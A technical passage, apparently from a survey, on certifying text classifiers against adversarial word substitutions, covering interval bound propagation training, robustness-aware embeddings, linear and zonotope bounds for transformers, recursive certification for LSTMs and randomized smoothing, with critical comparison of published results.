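Ordinary networks have hopelessly loose IBP bounds, as the 0.1% certified accuracy of Jia and colleagues' normally trained CNN illustrates. Certified training changes the network so that the bounds become tight. Each training example contributes two losses:

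$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}(z, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{z}, y)$$

The first term is the usual penalty for giving the correct label $y$ a low probability, computed from the scores $z$ of the unaltered text. The second applies the same penalty to the worst-case scores $\hat{z}$ from the interval calculation. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between them, though notation varies and some papers attach $\lambda$ to the ordinary loss. Jia and colleagues used a final weight of 0.8 on the worst-case term for IMDB reviews, and Huang and colleagues used 0.75.

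The interval rules consist of ordinary network operations, so the usual training algorithm can compute how each weight affects the worst-case loss. It then adjusts the weights to classify correctly while keeping the intervals narrow. Gowal and colleagues found that this works better than one would expect from such crude bounds. On CIFAR-10, they reduced the verified error, the share of test images without a proven correct label, from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%. In their experiments, the speed of IBP and the network's ability to adapt to it mattered more than the tightness of the bounds, although earlier work had suggested that progress required tighter bounds, which require more computation.

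Training with full-size boxes from the start can fail, probably because an untrained network's intervals are too wide to guide training. Jia and colleagues therefore start with each box shrunk to the original word vector and widen it gradually, raising a factor $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1 that scales the distance from the original word to each side of the box. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the box around "good" in the example gives scores in [0.2, 0.8], which is narrow enough for a certificate. In their main experiments, they raise $\lambda$ at the same time.

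They tested the schedule by removing parts of it and measuring certified accuracy on 1,000 IMDB development reviews. Besides the CNN and the LSTM, they trained a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors and ignores their order.

| Training schedule | Bag of words | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes and weight both increase | 68.8% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Full boxes from the start, weight increases | 46.6% | 67.6% | 43.7% |
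| Boxes increase, full weight from the start | 69.8% | 74.5% | 63.0% |
| Full boxes and full weight from the start | 66.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that gradual widening is important, which is clearly true for the CNN. For the LSTM, it makes a large difference when $\lambda$ rises slowly, but a difference of only one point when $\lambda$ is at its full value throughout, which could be chance with 1,000 reviews. Raising $\lambda$ slowly seems unnecessary, and all three models did slightly better without it.

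### Word vectors that fit into boxes

Training can't tighten the input boxes if the word vectors are fixed. Jia and colleagues start from GloVe vectors, a standard set of pre-trained embeddings with 300 coordinates, and pass each one through a small learned layer:

$$\phi(w) = \text{ReLU}\big(g(\phi^{\text{pre}}(w))\big)$$

Here $g$ is an affine transformation that the network learns during certified training. The layer must transform the vector of every substitute before IBP computes the box.

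The original box in the example was loose because the three words lie along a diagonal, and a box with sides parallel to the axes includes a lot of empty space around a diagonal. If the learned layer has an output $x_1 - 2x_2$, the three words get the values 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4, and an interval drawn around them is exact. This uses the same fact as the simplex. Jia and colleagues note that one can postpone drawing the box while the network processes each word separately, but not after it starts to combine words.

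The method barely works without this layer. Jia and colleagues could not train a CNN to a certified accuracy above 52.2% on the IMDB development set when they used the GloVe vectors directly, or when they kept the layer but drew the boxes around the GloVe vectors before applying it. A program that labelled every review "positive" would score about 50%, since its prediction never changes and is right about half the time.

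They also checked whether the learned layer shrinks the boxes by measuring their average width relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary. After certified training, the box was narrower than in the GloVe space for 78.2% of the words that have substitutes, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training, which is not much more than one would expect from an arbitrary transformation.

### Results for reviews and sentence pairs

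Jia and colleagues trained three architectures on IMDB and two on SNLI, where the model must decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, the attacker could alter only the second sentence. One of the SNLI models uses attention between the two sentences, so the experiments also tested the new softmax and product rules. Each cell below gives certified accuracy, then accuracy under the genetic attack, measured on 1,000 IMDB reviews or all 9,824 SNLI test examples.

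| Task and model | Ordinary training | Data augmentation | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 0.8% / 9.6% | 3.5% / 34.6% | 68.9% / 70.5% |
| IMDB, CNN | 0.1% / 7.9% | 0.3% / 35.2% | 74.2% / 75.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 0.0% / 6.9% | 0.0% / 33.0% | 63.0% / 64.7% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 2.3% / 40.5% | 7.7% / 68.5% | 72.7% / 75.0% |
| SNLI, attention | 1.4% / 40.3% | 1.4% / 70.8% | 72.4% / 73.7% |

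With certified training, certified accuracy is within 2.3 points of accuracy under attack in every row, so the remaining errors are mostly real weaknesses of the models, not failures of the proof method. On IMDB, it more than doubles the CNN's accuracy under attack compared with data augmentation. On SNLI, the advantage under attack is only 2.9 points for the attention model and 6.5 for the bag of words, probably because the sentences are short and a few random variants cover a larger part of the perturbation set. Augmentation is a reasonable choice on SNLI for someone who only needs to withstand this attack, but it gives almost no certificates.

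The LSTM does worst. It processes one word per step, and the bounds can loosen at each step. Jia and colleagues tested whether this makes long-range memory impossible to certify, using an artificial task with sequences of 3 to 10 words. The label depends on whether the first and last words match, and the attacker may replace everything in between with any word. An LSTM reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, although it first needed 50 passes through the data with ordinary training. An LSTM can therefore learn to retain information in a form that IBP can bound, but these sequences are far shorter than a film review.

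Certification substantially lowers clean accuracy. The IMDB CNN fell from 89% to 81%, and the SNLI bag of words from 83% to 79%. The certified CNN was right on only 86% of its own training reviews, less than the ordinary CNN achieved on new ones, so overfitting doesn't explain the loss. Making the certified CNN deeper or wider didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might.

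Interval bounds require a modest amount of computation for models of this size. One pass through the training data took two to four times as long as in ordinary training. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the CNN took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews ran for over three hours. A developer can therefore compute certified accuracy after every training pass, whereas running the attack that often would be impractical.

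Certified training also changed the kind of mistake the model makes. Jia and colleagues looked at reviews that the CNN classified correctly until the attack altered them. Before the attack, the ordinary CNN was more than 70% confident in the correct label for 92% of these reviews, and the certified one for only 14%. A user could therefore be especially suspicious of the certified CNN's low-confidence predictions, which wouldn't work for the ordinary CNN. When the attack did fool the certified CNN, it almost always needed to change only a couple of words.

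### Results checked by exhaustive search

Huang and colleagues also measured the true robust accuracy of their certified models by trying every variant. They took synonyms from PPDB, a paraphrase database, and kept only those with the same part of speech as the original word. The networks were very small, with a single convolutional layer followed by an average and one to three further layers. All the certified models were trained against up to three edits.

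In the following table, the first number in each cell is clean accuracy and the second is the share of test texts for which the model was correct on every variant. The SST columns allow up to three edits, and the AG News column allows up to two because searching with a third would have required too much computation.

| Training | SST, typos | SST, synonyms | AG News, typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% / 10.3% | 84.8% / 69.8% | 89.5% / 65.1% |
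| Data augmentation | 79.8% / 13.7% | 85.4% / 71.6% | 88.4% / 72.0% |
| Adversarial | 79.0% / 25.8% | 85.0% / 74.6% | 90.5% / 81.6% |
| Certified (IBP) | 74.2% / 73.1% | 81.7% / 76.5% | 87.6% / 87.1% |

The case for certified training is much stronger for typos than for synonyms. With typos on SST, it nearly triples the robust accuracy of adversarial training, and almost every sentence the certified model classifies correctly is robust to all the permitted typos. On AG News it also improves robust accuracy, but clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower than with ordinary training. For synonyms, robust accuracy is only 1.9 points higher than with adversarial training, or about 35 of the 1,821 test sentences, and clean accuracy is 3.3 points lower. The synonym perturbation sets are also small enough for a developer to train adversarially and check every variant.

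These numbers measure actual robustness, and IBP can prove only part of it. Huang and colleagues present the certified accuracies as curves and describe the bounds for the AG News model as very tight compared with exhaustive search. IBP needs far less computation. An AG News text can have 260,282 variants with up to two typos, and exhaustive search must run the network on each one. IBP evaluates the corners in the first layer, and the remaining layers then take about as much arithmetic as two runs of the network.

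The bounds were very loose for networks without certified training. Huang and colleagues suspected that the substitutes were too far apart in the embedding space, which would make the simplex large. So they repeated the synonym experiments with counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms closer together. The number of sentences IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%, with the largest increase for an ordinarily trained network and one substitution. Clean accuracy fell slightly. They warn that the bounds would probably be looser for networks deeper than theirs, which have few layers.

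### Pulling synonyms closer together

In *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained the embeddings to make the boxes narrow. They prove that, for a network with fixed weights, the width of the output intervals is at most a constant times the largest distance between a word and its substitutes, measured coordinate by coordinate.

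Simply pulling synonyms together would eventually collapse the vocabulary, because chains of neighbours connect "good" to "bad". Wang and colleagues add a force in the other direction. For each word $w$ they minimise

$$\Big\| \max_{w' \in S(w)} |\phi(w) - \phi(w')| \Big\|_1 \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\tilde{w}} \min\big(d(w,\tilde{w}), \alpha\big) \;+\; \alpha$$

The first term takes the largest difference between $w$ and its synonyms in each coordinate and adds these up. The second rewards distance $d$ from $M$ randomly chosen words $\tilde{w}$, up to a limit $\alpha$. A small $\alpha$ makes all words similar and reduces clean accuracy, while a large one lets the boxes grow again. Adding up all the coordinates is important because IBP uses the whole box. Penalising only the widest coordinate reduced certified accuracy on IMDB from 84.78% to 60.60%.

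They combined this loss with IBP training on a somewhat larger CNN and compared it with their own carefully tuned plain IBP training. Certified accuracy rose from 76.73% to 84.78% on IMDB, from 88.72% to 93.66% on Yelp reviews and from 69.15% to 76.95% on SST-2, a version of SST. On IMDB they needed only half as many passes through the data, and training took half an hour on one consumer graphics card. Network size explains little of the gain, because a simpler CNN improved almost as much, from 76.00% to 84.40%.

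Part of the 8-point improvement comes from a larger vocabulary. Jia and colleagues had deleted words that the attacker can't change, but Wang and colleagues kept many of them because removing them would have left some short Yelp reviews empty. When Wang and colleagues used the smaller vocabulary on IMDB, certified accuracy was 82.40% with the new embeddings and 76.16% without them, which is still a considerable improvement of 6.2 points.

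For plain IBP training on IMDB, their accuracy under the genetic attack is 74.90%, which is lower than the certified accuracy of 76.73%. That would be impossible if both were measured on the same texts with the same model. They ran the attack on a random sample of 1,000 texts, so the most likely explanation is that the sample was slightly harder than average.

The new embeddings work surprisingly well even without IBP training. Wang and colleagues trained the embeddings first, then trained the rest of the network normally for a single pass, and certified 72.37% of IMDB reviews. Further normal training reduced the figure, presumably because nothing stopped the later layers from amplifying small differences. When the synonym table used in training contained only some of the substitutes that the certificate had to cover, results from plain IBP training deteriorated quickly as the table shrank,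 while those from the new embeddings with normal training remained fairly stable. This stability is useful because a defender may later want to add words to the table. Wang and colleagues did not extend the method to BERT, whose attention layers make interval bounds too loose.

### Bounding slopes instead of values

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, limit how steeply the network's outputs can change. They compute a matrix whose entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output $i$ with respect to input coordinate $j$, anywhere in the permitted input range. If a substitution changes the coordinates by $\delta_j$, output $i$ can change by at most

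$$\sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

Training adds the sum of the matrix entries to the loss, which makes the network less sensitive in general. In the example, the slopes are 1 and 2. Replacing "good" with "great" changes both coordinates by 0.2, so the score could fall by at most 0.6, from 0.6 to 0. This bound is better than the box's −0.2 but well below the true score of 0.4, because it ignores the direction of each change and therefore misses that the two effects partly cancel.

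Bouri and Saoud report a certified accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB, about 16.7% above IBP. If they mean percentage points, their IBP baseline is around 67.6%, far below the 76.73% that Wang and colleagues got from plain IBP with better tuning. Wang and colleagues' own method reached 84.78%, so it isn't clear that bounding slopes has any advantage on this dataset. Bouri and Saoud also call IBP computationally intensive, which is hard to reconcile with 5 seconds for 1,000 reviews, at least for small networks. Their other criticism, that IBP's estimates are too conservative, is much better supported.

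In 2026 Bouri and colleagues added limits on curvature, meaning how quickly the slopes change. They report 90.7% certified accuracy on a Yahoo dataset, 23.4% more than with slope limits alone. Their certificate adds a quadratic term for curvature to the sum above. But the slope limits already hold over the whole input range, so the sum is a valid bound without the extra term, which can only make it wider. Any real gain must therefore come from the training penalty, which favours smoother networks.

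## Tighter bounds for recurrent networks and transformers

Interval bounds become loose in deep networks because an interval records a value's range but not how that value depends on the input. For example, if a network computes $x - x$ for an input $x$ in [0, 1], the output is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies of $x$ as unrelated and returns [−1, 1].

In a text classifier, substituting one word can affect nearly every later activation, so the error from bounding activations independently occurs in every layer and builds up with depth. Tighter methods track how each activation depends on the input, which lets related changes cancel but takes more memory and computation.

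### How a transformer loosens intervals

Transformers such as BERT use attention layers, which compute query, key and value vectors for each word. The dot product of one word's query and another word's key gives an attention score. Softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. A substitution usually changes a word's query, key and value together, but IBP treats the three changes as independent.

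Suppose a word attends to itself with query $x$ and key $1 - x$, where $x$ lies in [0, 1]. The score $x(1-x)$ then lies in [0, 0.25]. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of the query and the key, which are both [0, 1], so it gives the score the interval [0, 1], four times as wide as the true range.

Softmax adds to the error because it depends only on differences between scores. If two words both have the score $x$, each gets a weight of 0.5 whatever the value of $x$, but IBP returns a wide interval because it treats the two scores as unrelated.

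Layer normalisation is even harder to bound. It subtracts the mean of the activations at a position and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose two activations are $x$ and $x + 2$, with $x$ in [−2, 2]. They always differ by 2, so their standard deviation is always 1. But IBP tracks only their separate intervals, [−2, 2] and [0, 4]. These overlap, so IBP includes the case where the activations are equal and the standard deviation is 0. Dividing by a number that might be 0 gives an infinite bound. Real networks add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the bound finite but still very large.

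### Linear bounds carried back to the input

One repair is to bound each activation $h$ by two linear functions of the input instead of two numbers:

$$\underline{a} \cdot x + \underline{b} \;\le\; h(x) \;\le\; \overline{a} \cdot x + \overline{b}$$

Affine layers then add no error, and $x - x$ comes out as 0 because the coefficients cancel. Other functions need one straight line above and one below. For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, the upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line is $\alpha x$, where $\alpha$ can be any number from 0 to 1.

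For $x$ in [−1, 1], $\text{ReLU}(x) - x/2$ has range [0, 0.5], but IBP gives [−0.5, 1.5]. The upper line for the ReLU is $x/2 + 1/2$, so subtracting $x/2$ gives an upper bound of 0.5. The lower line is $\alpha x$, which gives a lower bound of 0 when $\alpha = 1/2$ but only −0.5 when $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$. All three choices of $\alpha$ are sound, but a poor one can make certification fail.

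At the end, the method turns the linear function back into a number. If the attacker can move the word vectors $x_0$ by a Euclidean distance of at most $\epsilon$, the smallest possible value of the lower bound is

$$\underline{a} \cdot x_0 + \underline{b} - \epsilon\,\|\underline{a}\|_2$$

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, extended this approach to attention. The new difficulty was the product of two quantities that both vary. Suppose $q$ lies in $[l_q, u_q]$ and $k$ in $[l_k, u_k]$. Then $(q - l_q)(k - l_k)$ and $(q - l_q)(u_k - k)$ can't be negative, and multiplying them out gives

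$$l_k q + l_q k - l_q l_k \;\le\; qk \;\le\; u_k q + l_q k - l_q u_k$$

Both bounds are linear in $q$ and $k$, and Shi and colleagues prove that no other planes enclose the product more tightly on average. An earlier verifier for recurrent networks searched for such planes by gradient descent, which would take too long for the many products in a transformer. For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials, add them up, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and apply the product bounds again.

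### Certified radii for one to three layers

Shi and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with four attention heads and hidden sizes of 256 for attention and 512 for the feed-forward layers. They let one word's vector move in any direction and searched for the largest distance at which the proof still held. They also tried every word in the vocabulary at that position and recorded the nearest one that changed the label, since no valid certificate can extend beyond it.

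The results below are Euclidean distances for ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words, averaged over all choices of the word to change.

| Dataset and depth | IBP | Linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
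| SST, 1 layer | $2.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST, 2 layers | $3.8 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST, 3 layers | $6.7 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

Each extra layer shrinks the distance by a factor of 300 to 1,400 with IBP and 1.4 to 3.2 with linear bounds. The last column hardly changes, so deeper models don't seem much more fragile. Most of the decline comes from looser bounds. Certified training would have helped IBP, but these models didn't have it.

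When two words could move in texts of at most 16 words, the linear bounds certified about half the distance, which came to 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 for the three SST models.

These numbers are more useful as a test of the bounds than as certificates against word swaps. To certify a single swap, one can run the model on every permitted word, as Shi and colleagues did for the last column. Bounds become necessary when several words can change at once, but they are looser in that case.

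A small certified distance may also indicate that the prediction depends on that word. SST includes sentiment ratings for single words, and Shi and colleagues scored each word by how far its rating was from neutral. In 100 sentences, the words with the smallest certified distances had an average score of 0.57, and those with the largest averaged 0.01. Ranking words by gradient size gave averages of 0.47 and 0.40, so it barely separated important words from unimportant ones.

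All these results depend on an architectural change by Shi and colleagues, who removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalisation. In the one-layer Yelp model with standard normalisation, the certified distance was only about 0.1% of the distance to the nearest harmful word, compared with 48% after the change. Removing the division lowered clean accuracy only slightly in these small models, from 91.7% to 91.5%.

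### What the linear bounds cost

A program can compute linear bounds in two directions. The forward method starts at the input and bounds each activation directly in terms of the changed words. The backward method starts at the activation being bounded and substitutes the bounds of earlier layers, one layer at a time, until only the input remains.

Backward bounds are usually tighter. The forward method multiplies the gap between the upper and lower coefficients by the absolute values of the weights at each layer, much as IBP does with the radius. The backward method multiplies the coefficients by the weights themselves, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. But attention connects every position to every other, so the number of coefficient matrices in a purely backward method grows with the square of the text length.

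Shi and colleagues therefore compute bounds forward through attention layers and backward through all other layers, which makes the number of matrices proportional to the input length. They compared the three methods on models a quarter of the usual width, using one NVIDIA TITAN X graphics card.

| Method | Yelp distance | Yelp time | SST distance | SST time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 0.599 | 12.4 s | 0.366 | 12.6 s |
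| Backward only | 0.947 | 140.4 s | 0.439 | 178.8 s |
| Combined | 0.946 | 26.0 s | 0.439 | 24.3 s |

The combined method loses almost nothing and is five to seven times faster than the backward one. It is still far slower than IBP.

Deriving such rules by hand for each new architecture is laborious and error-prone. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) automated the work with auto_LiRPA, an open-source library presented in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*. The library treats a network as a graph of elementary operations and combines the bounds for each operation, much as deep-learning software combines derivatives. The resulting bounds are differentiable, so developers can also use them for certified training, including for transformers.

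Xu and colleagues also handle synonym swaps directly instead of putting a ball around each word vector. A linear bound is a sum with one contribution per word, so dynamic programming can find its minimum for a limited number of swaps. Let $g_{i,j}$ be the smallest total for the first $i$ words with at most $j$ swaps, and $a_i$ the coefficients for word $i$. Then

$$g_{i,j} = \min\Big(g_{i-1,j} + a_i \cdot \phi(x_i),\;\; g_{i-1,j-1} + \min_{w \in S(x,i)} a_i \cdot \phi(w)\Big)$$

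If the most damaging swaps for three words lower the bound by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, two swaps can lower it by at most 0.3, which is exactly what this calculation gives. A box around all the positions would allow for 0.35, and the stretched simplex for 0.4. The linear function may approximate the network loosely, but this last step adds no further error.

### Choosing between two planes

The planes for a product have equally good alternatives. For the upper bound, $l_k q + u_q k - u_q l_k$ is also valid. In the example with query $x$ and key $1 - x$, the first plane gives the upper bound $x$ and this one gives $1 - x$. Each can be as high as 1, so neither alone improves on IBP. Because both planes are valid upper bounds, so is their average, which is 0.5 everywhere and halves the interval.

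Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use this idea in a verifier called BuFFeT. They mix the two planes with weights $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$, and show that choosing $\alpha$ amounts to choosing the slope of the lower line under a ReLU. One version of BuFFeT sets $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 for each product by a simple rule. The other starts with initial values of $\alpha$, computes the final bound and adjusts all the values by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or it runs out of attempts.

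The tests covered ten models trained on SST or Yelp, with 140 verification problems for each model. Some were transformers with one, two, three or six layers, eight attention heads and a hidden size of 512. The others were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer relative of BERT with a hidden size of 312. On one-layer models, the rule and the optimisation both certified about the same distances as the 2020 method. On six-layer models, the rule certified distances up to 1.8 times as large as the 2020 method did, and the optimisation up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT the improvement reached about 2.7 times. The optimisation did worse than the 2020 method on only one problem.

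These are the largest improvements on individual problems, but the perturbation is still very small. Only one word vector changes, and the sum of the absolute changes to its coordinates is limited. There is no synonym table, so certifying real substitutions would require checking which words fall within that limit. The standard models also omit the variance from layer normalisation, as in 2020. The optimisation requires repeated bound calculations, although Liu and colleagues consider the extra time acceptable.

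*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) tightens the bounds on softmax, another part of attention. It reports that its bounds verified a considerably larger share of 500 test images than the earlier linear ones. However, the experiments used small attention networks for handwritten digits, and it's unclear how much the bounds would help with text.

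### Zonotopes

A zonotope also keeps track of shared inputs, but in a different form. It writes each activation as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols, which can each take any value in [−1, 1]:

$$h = c + \sum_i e_i\,\varepsilon_i$$

An input $x$ in [0, 1] becomes $0.5 + 0.5\varepsilon_1$. Both copies of $x$ in $x - x$ contain the same symbol $\varepsilon_1$, so they cancel to 0. *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models* (2021) explains that an affine layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, but generally does not map a box to a box.

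A ReLU requires a new symbol to represent the error of approximating it with a straight line. For $x = \varepsilon_1$ in [−1, 1], the expression $0.25 + 0.5\varepsilon_1 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$ encloses the ReLU's output. Subtracting $x/2$ removes $\varepsilon_1$ and leaves $0.25 + 0.25\varepsilon_2$, which gives the exact range of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - x/2$, [0, 0.5].

Attention is harder because multiplying two zonotopes produces squares and products of symbols, which don't fit the formula above. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (2024) notes that ordinary zonotopes have no exact rule for multiplication, but polynomial zonotopes do because they keep the higher powers. An ordinary zonotope has to cover the extra terms with new symbols. In the example with query $x$ and key $1 - x$, the score is $0.25 - 0.25\varepsilon_1^2$. Treating $\varepsilon_1^2$ like a product of two different symbols, which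 can range over [−1, 1], bounds the score by [0, 0.5]. Since a square can't be negative, $\varepsilon_1^2$ actually lies in [0, 1], which gives the exact range [0, 0.25].

The new symbols also take a lot of memory. A text of 32 words with 512 activations per word has 16,384 activations. If one nonlinear layer adds a symbol for each, storing how every activation depends on every new symbol takes 268 million numbers, or about a gigabyte. The next layer adds more. Verifiers therefore limit the number of symbols. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes occasionally removing some by a heuristic rule. The enclosure must then grow to cover the variation those symbols represented, which loses some of the dependence that the zonotope records.

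Bonaert and colleagues applied zonotopes to transformers in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). According to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), their techniques include reducing the number of noise symbols to save time and using the fact that softmax weights sum to 1. The softmax technique addresses the error that makes IBP return an interval for the average of two equal values.

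Tracking error more carefully slows its growth but doesn't stop it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which aimed to certify findings about a network's internals, tested a related method on a tiny four-layer transformer with artificial data. At a perturbation of 0.005, passing the sets through one layer after another certified 12.5% of cases at layer 2 and none at layer 3. At 0.01, it certified none at either layer.

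An alternative in the same work approximates all the earlier layers by a single linear function and avoids this collapse. But it estimates the approximation error from 30 sampled points. The error could be larger between them, so a result that relies on this estimate isn't strictly a proof.

### Programmable edits in recurrent networks

The methods above assume that each word stays in its place. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, let the defender specify the allowed edits in a small language that includes insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps. They trained models on AG News and SST-2 by searching for harmful examples of one group of edits and enclosing the other group in an abstract region. A search that isn't exhaustive can miss harmful edits, so the training improves robustness without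 certifying it against all the allowed edits.

In 2021 the same researchers published ARC (Abstractive Recursive Certification), which does certify such edits for LSTMs. An LSTM reads from left to right and stores what it has read in a hidden state, so a verifier can group edited texts by their progress and the number of edits so far. For substitutions, let $H_{i,j}$ be a box containing every state the network could be in after $i$ words and $j$ swaps, and let $F$ be one step of the LSTM. The recursion is, in outline,

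$$H_{i,j} = \text{box}\Big(F(x_i, H_{i-1,j}) \;\cup \bigcup_{w \in S(x,i)} F(w, H_{i-1,j-1})\Big)$$

A deletion is just as easy to represent, because the network skips the word and its state stays the same. For a 33-word text with eight substitutes per word and up to three words replaced, the method computes about 130 boxes instead of checking 2.8 million texts. It also accounts for the limit on the number of edits, which ordinary IBP can't do.

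ARC's bounds loosen because each step merges several sets of states into one box, and the interval rules carry the extra volume forward. Bouri and colleagues write that ARC becomes less effective as the number of allowed substitutions increases. It is also hard to apply to transformers, in which every position can attend to the whole text and no single state summarises the words read so far.

### Limits on slope and curvature

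Bouri and Saoud derived their slope limits for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a state space model that also processes text as a sequence. The curvature limits that they added with Erradi in 2026, called the Smooth Growth Bound Tensor (S-GBT), bound the second derivatives:

$$\left|\frac{\partial^2 F_i}{\partial x_j\,\partial x_k}\right| \;\le\; T_{ijk}$$

For a CNN, these limits come directly from the weights. Each entry is the product of two maximum filter weights and the greatest curvature of the activation function, which for tanh is $4/(3\sqrt{3})$, or about 0.77. Training penalises these entries along with the slope limits.

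Bouri and colleagues' theory provides a certificate, but none of the accuracy gains they report are certified. The 90.7% they call certified robust accuracy on Yahoo is the CNN's accuracy under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of substitutions by particle swarm optimisation. The 23.4% improvement is the difference between that figure and the CNN's 67.3% under the same attack with slope limits alone.

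The 84.3% that Bouri and Saoud reported for IMDB also seems to be accuracy under attack. The 2026 comparison lists 84.3% for their method under PSO and 67.6% for an IBP-trained LSTM, matching the claimed 16.7-point advantage. If so, it can't be compared with the 84.78% certified accuracy that Wang and colleagues obtained on IMDB by adjusting the embeddings.

Bouri and colleagues also define accuracy under attack on a set of 1,000 texts that the model classified correctly beforehand, so its ordinary mistakes don't lower the figure. Multiplying this figure by clean accuracy gives a rough estimate of the share of all texts that the model classifies correctly both before and during the attack. Each method's cell below lists clean accuracy, accuracy under PSO, and this product, in that order.

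| Dataset and network | Slope limits | Slope and curvature limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% / 84.3% / 76% | 79.4% / 92.3% / 73% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 89.6% / 84.3% / 76% | 88.4% / 92.4% / 82% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% / 67.3% / 49% | 63.3% / 90.7% / 57% |
| Yahoo, LSTM | 73.0% / 68.6% / 50% | 66.4% / 89.8% / 60% |

On this measure, the gain on Yahoo is 8 to 10 points instead of more than 20, and the IMDB CNN gets slightly worse. Even this may overstate the gain, because the older figures may already be shares of all test texts, as such results usually are. In that case, they need no multiplication, and slope limits alone do better in every row.

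The formula also doesn't certify a whole LSTM, because the method computes its limits only for the last step in each reading direction. If an attacker changes an earlier word, the state that enters the last step changes too, and a certificate would have to bound that change through all the steps in between. The penalty may well make LSTMs more robust anyway, since every step shares the same weights.

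### Why large pretrained models are out of reach

The most basic obstacle is that the bounds loosen as layers are added. In Shi and colleagues' experiments on Yelp, the certified distance fell from 48% of the distance to the nearest harmful word with one layer to 7% with three. They left out the base version of BERT, which has twelve layers, because they considered it too hard to verify tightly. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still used at most six layers and one changed word. BERT also uses standard layer normalisation, and removing the division from a pretrained model would change every later activation, so the model would need retraining.

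Memory would be a problem even if the bounds were tight. For a text of 512 tokens, each layer of BERT's base version computes 3.1 million attention scores across its 12 heads. A linear lower bound on each score needs 768 coefficients for every word that may change. For one word, that is 2.4 billion coefficients per layer, or nearly 10 gigabytes in 32-bit precision, and the upper bounds need the same amount. If all 512 tokens may change, the lower bounds alone take about 5 terabytes per layer. A program can save memory by processing the coefficients in pieces, but it still has to compute all of them.

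All these methods also need white-box access, meaning access to the weights and every operation in the network, so a company can analyse its own model, but a customer who only receives labels through an online service can't.

Subword tokenizers complicate certification even for someone with full access to the model. The bounds assume that a substitute occupies the same position as the original word. If "gives" is one token and its replacement splits into two, every later token shifts by one position and gets a different position vector. A box around the old and new vectors at each position would then have to cover unrelated words. Certifying each arrangement separately would mean checking over a million arrangements for just 20 words that can each take up one or two tokens. Restricting the synonym table to substitutes with the same number of tokens as the original word avoids the problem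 but makes the perturbation set smaller.

Models can be trained to have tighter bounds, but this usually lowers their accuracy. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, IBP training reduced the clean accuracy of an LSTM from 89.1% to 77.6% on IMDB and from 74.7% to 54.3% on the ten-class Yahoo dataset. An organisation that chose a large pretrained model for its accuracy would have little reason to accept such a loss, particularly if the certificates covered only a few substitutions.

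## Smoothing by random synonym substitution

Randomized smoothing can certify a classifier built on BERT without computing any bounds inside BERT. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which decides by a vote over randomly altered copies of the text. Swapping some words in the text changes which copies are possible, but if most of them stay the same, so do most of the votes, regardless of how the base classifier works. A label that wins by a large enough margin therefore keeps winning after every permitted change.

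*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) developed the usual procedure for images, which adds Gaussian noise to the pixels. It gave certificates for ImageNet, where no other certified defence had been practical. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that randomized smoothing doesn't require Gaussian noise or continuous data. For text, the random change can be a word substitution.

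### From random copies to a certificate

Most smoothing methods for text follow some version of these steps:

1. Train the base classifier on randomly altered texts.
2. Draw a few altered copies of the input and note which label gets the most votes.
3. Draw a larger, fresh set of copies and count the votes for that label.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the label's true vote share, which is the share it would get over all possible copies.
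5. Certify the input if the bound is high enough to survive the worst permitted change. Otherwise abstain.

Training the base classifier on altered texts is important because it will vote on texts that look quite different from ordinary ones. Cohen and colleagues similarly note that a network trained only on clean images may fail on noisy ones.

Step 3 uses a fresh sample because reusing the first one would overstate the leading label's share. For example, if two labels each have a true share of 50%, one will usually lead in any given sample, and its share there will be above 50%. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the label and 100,000 to estimate its share.

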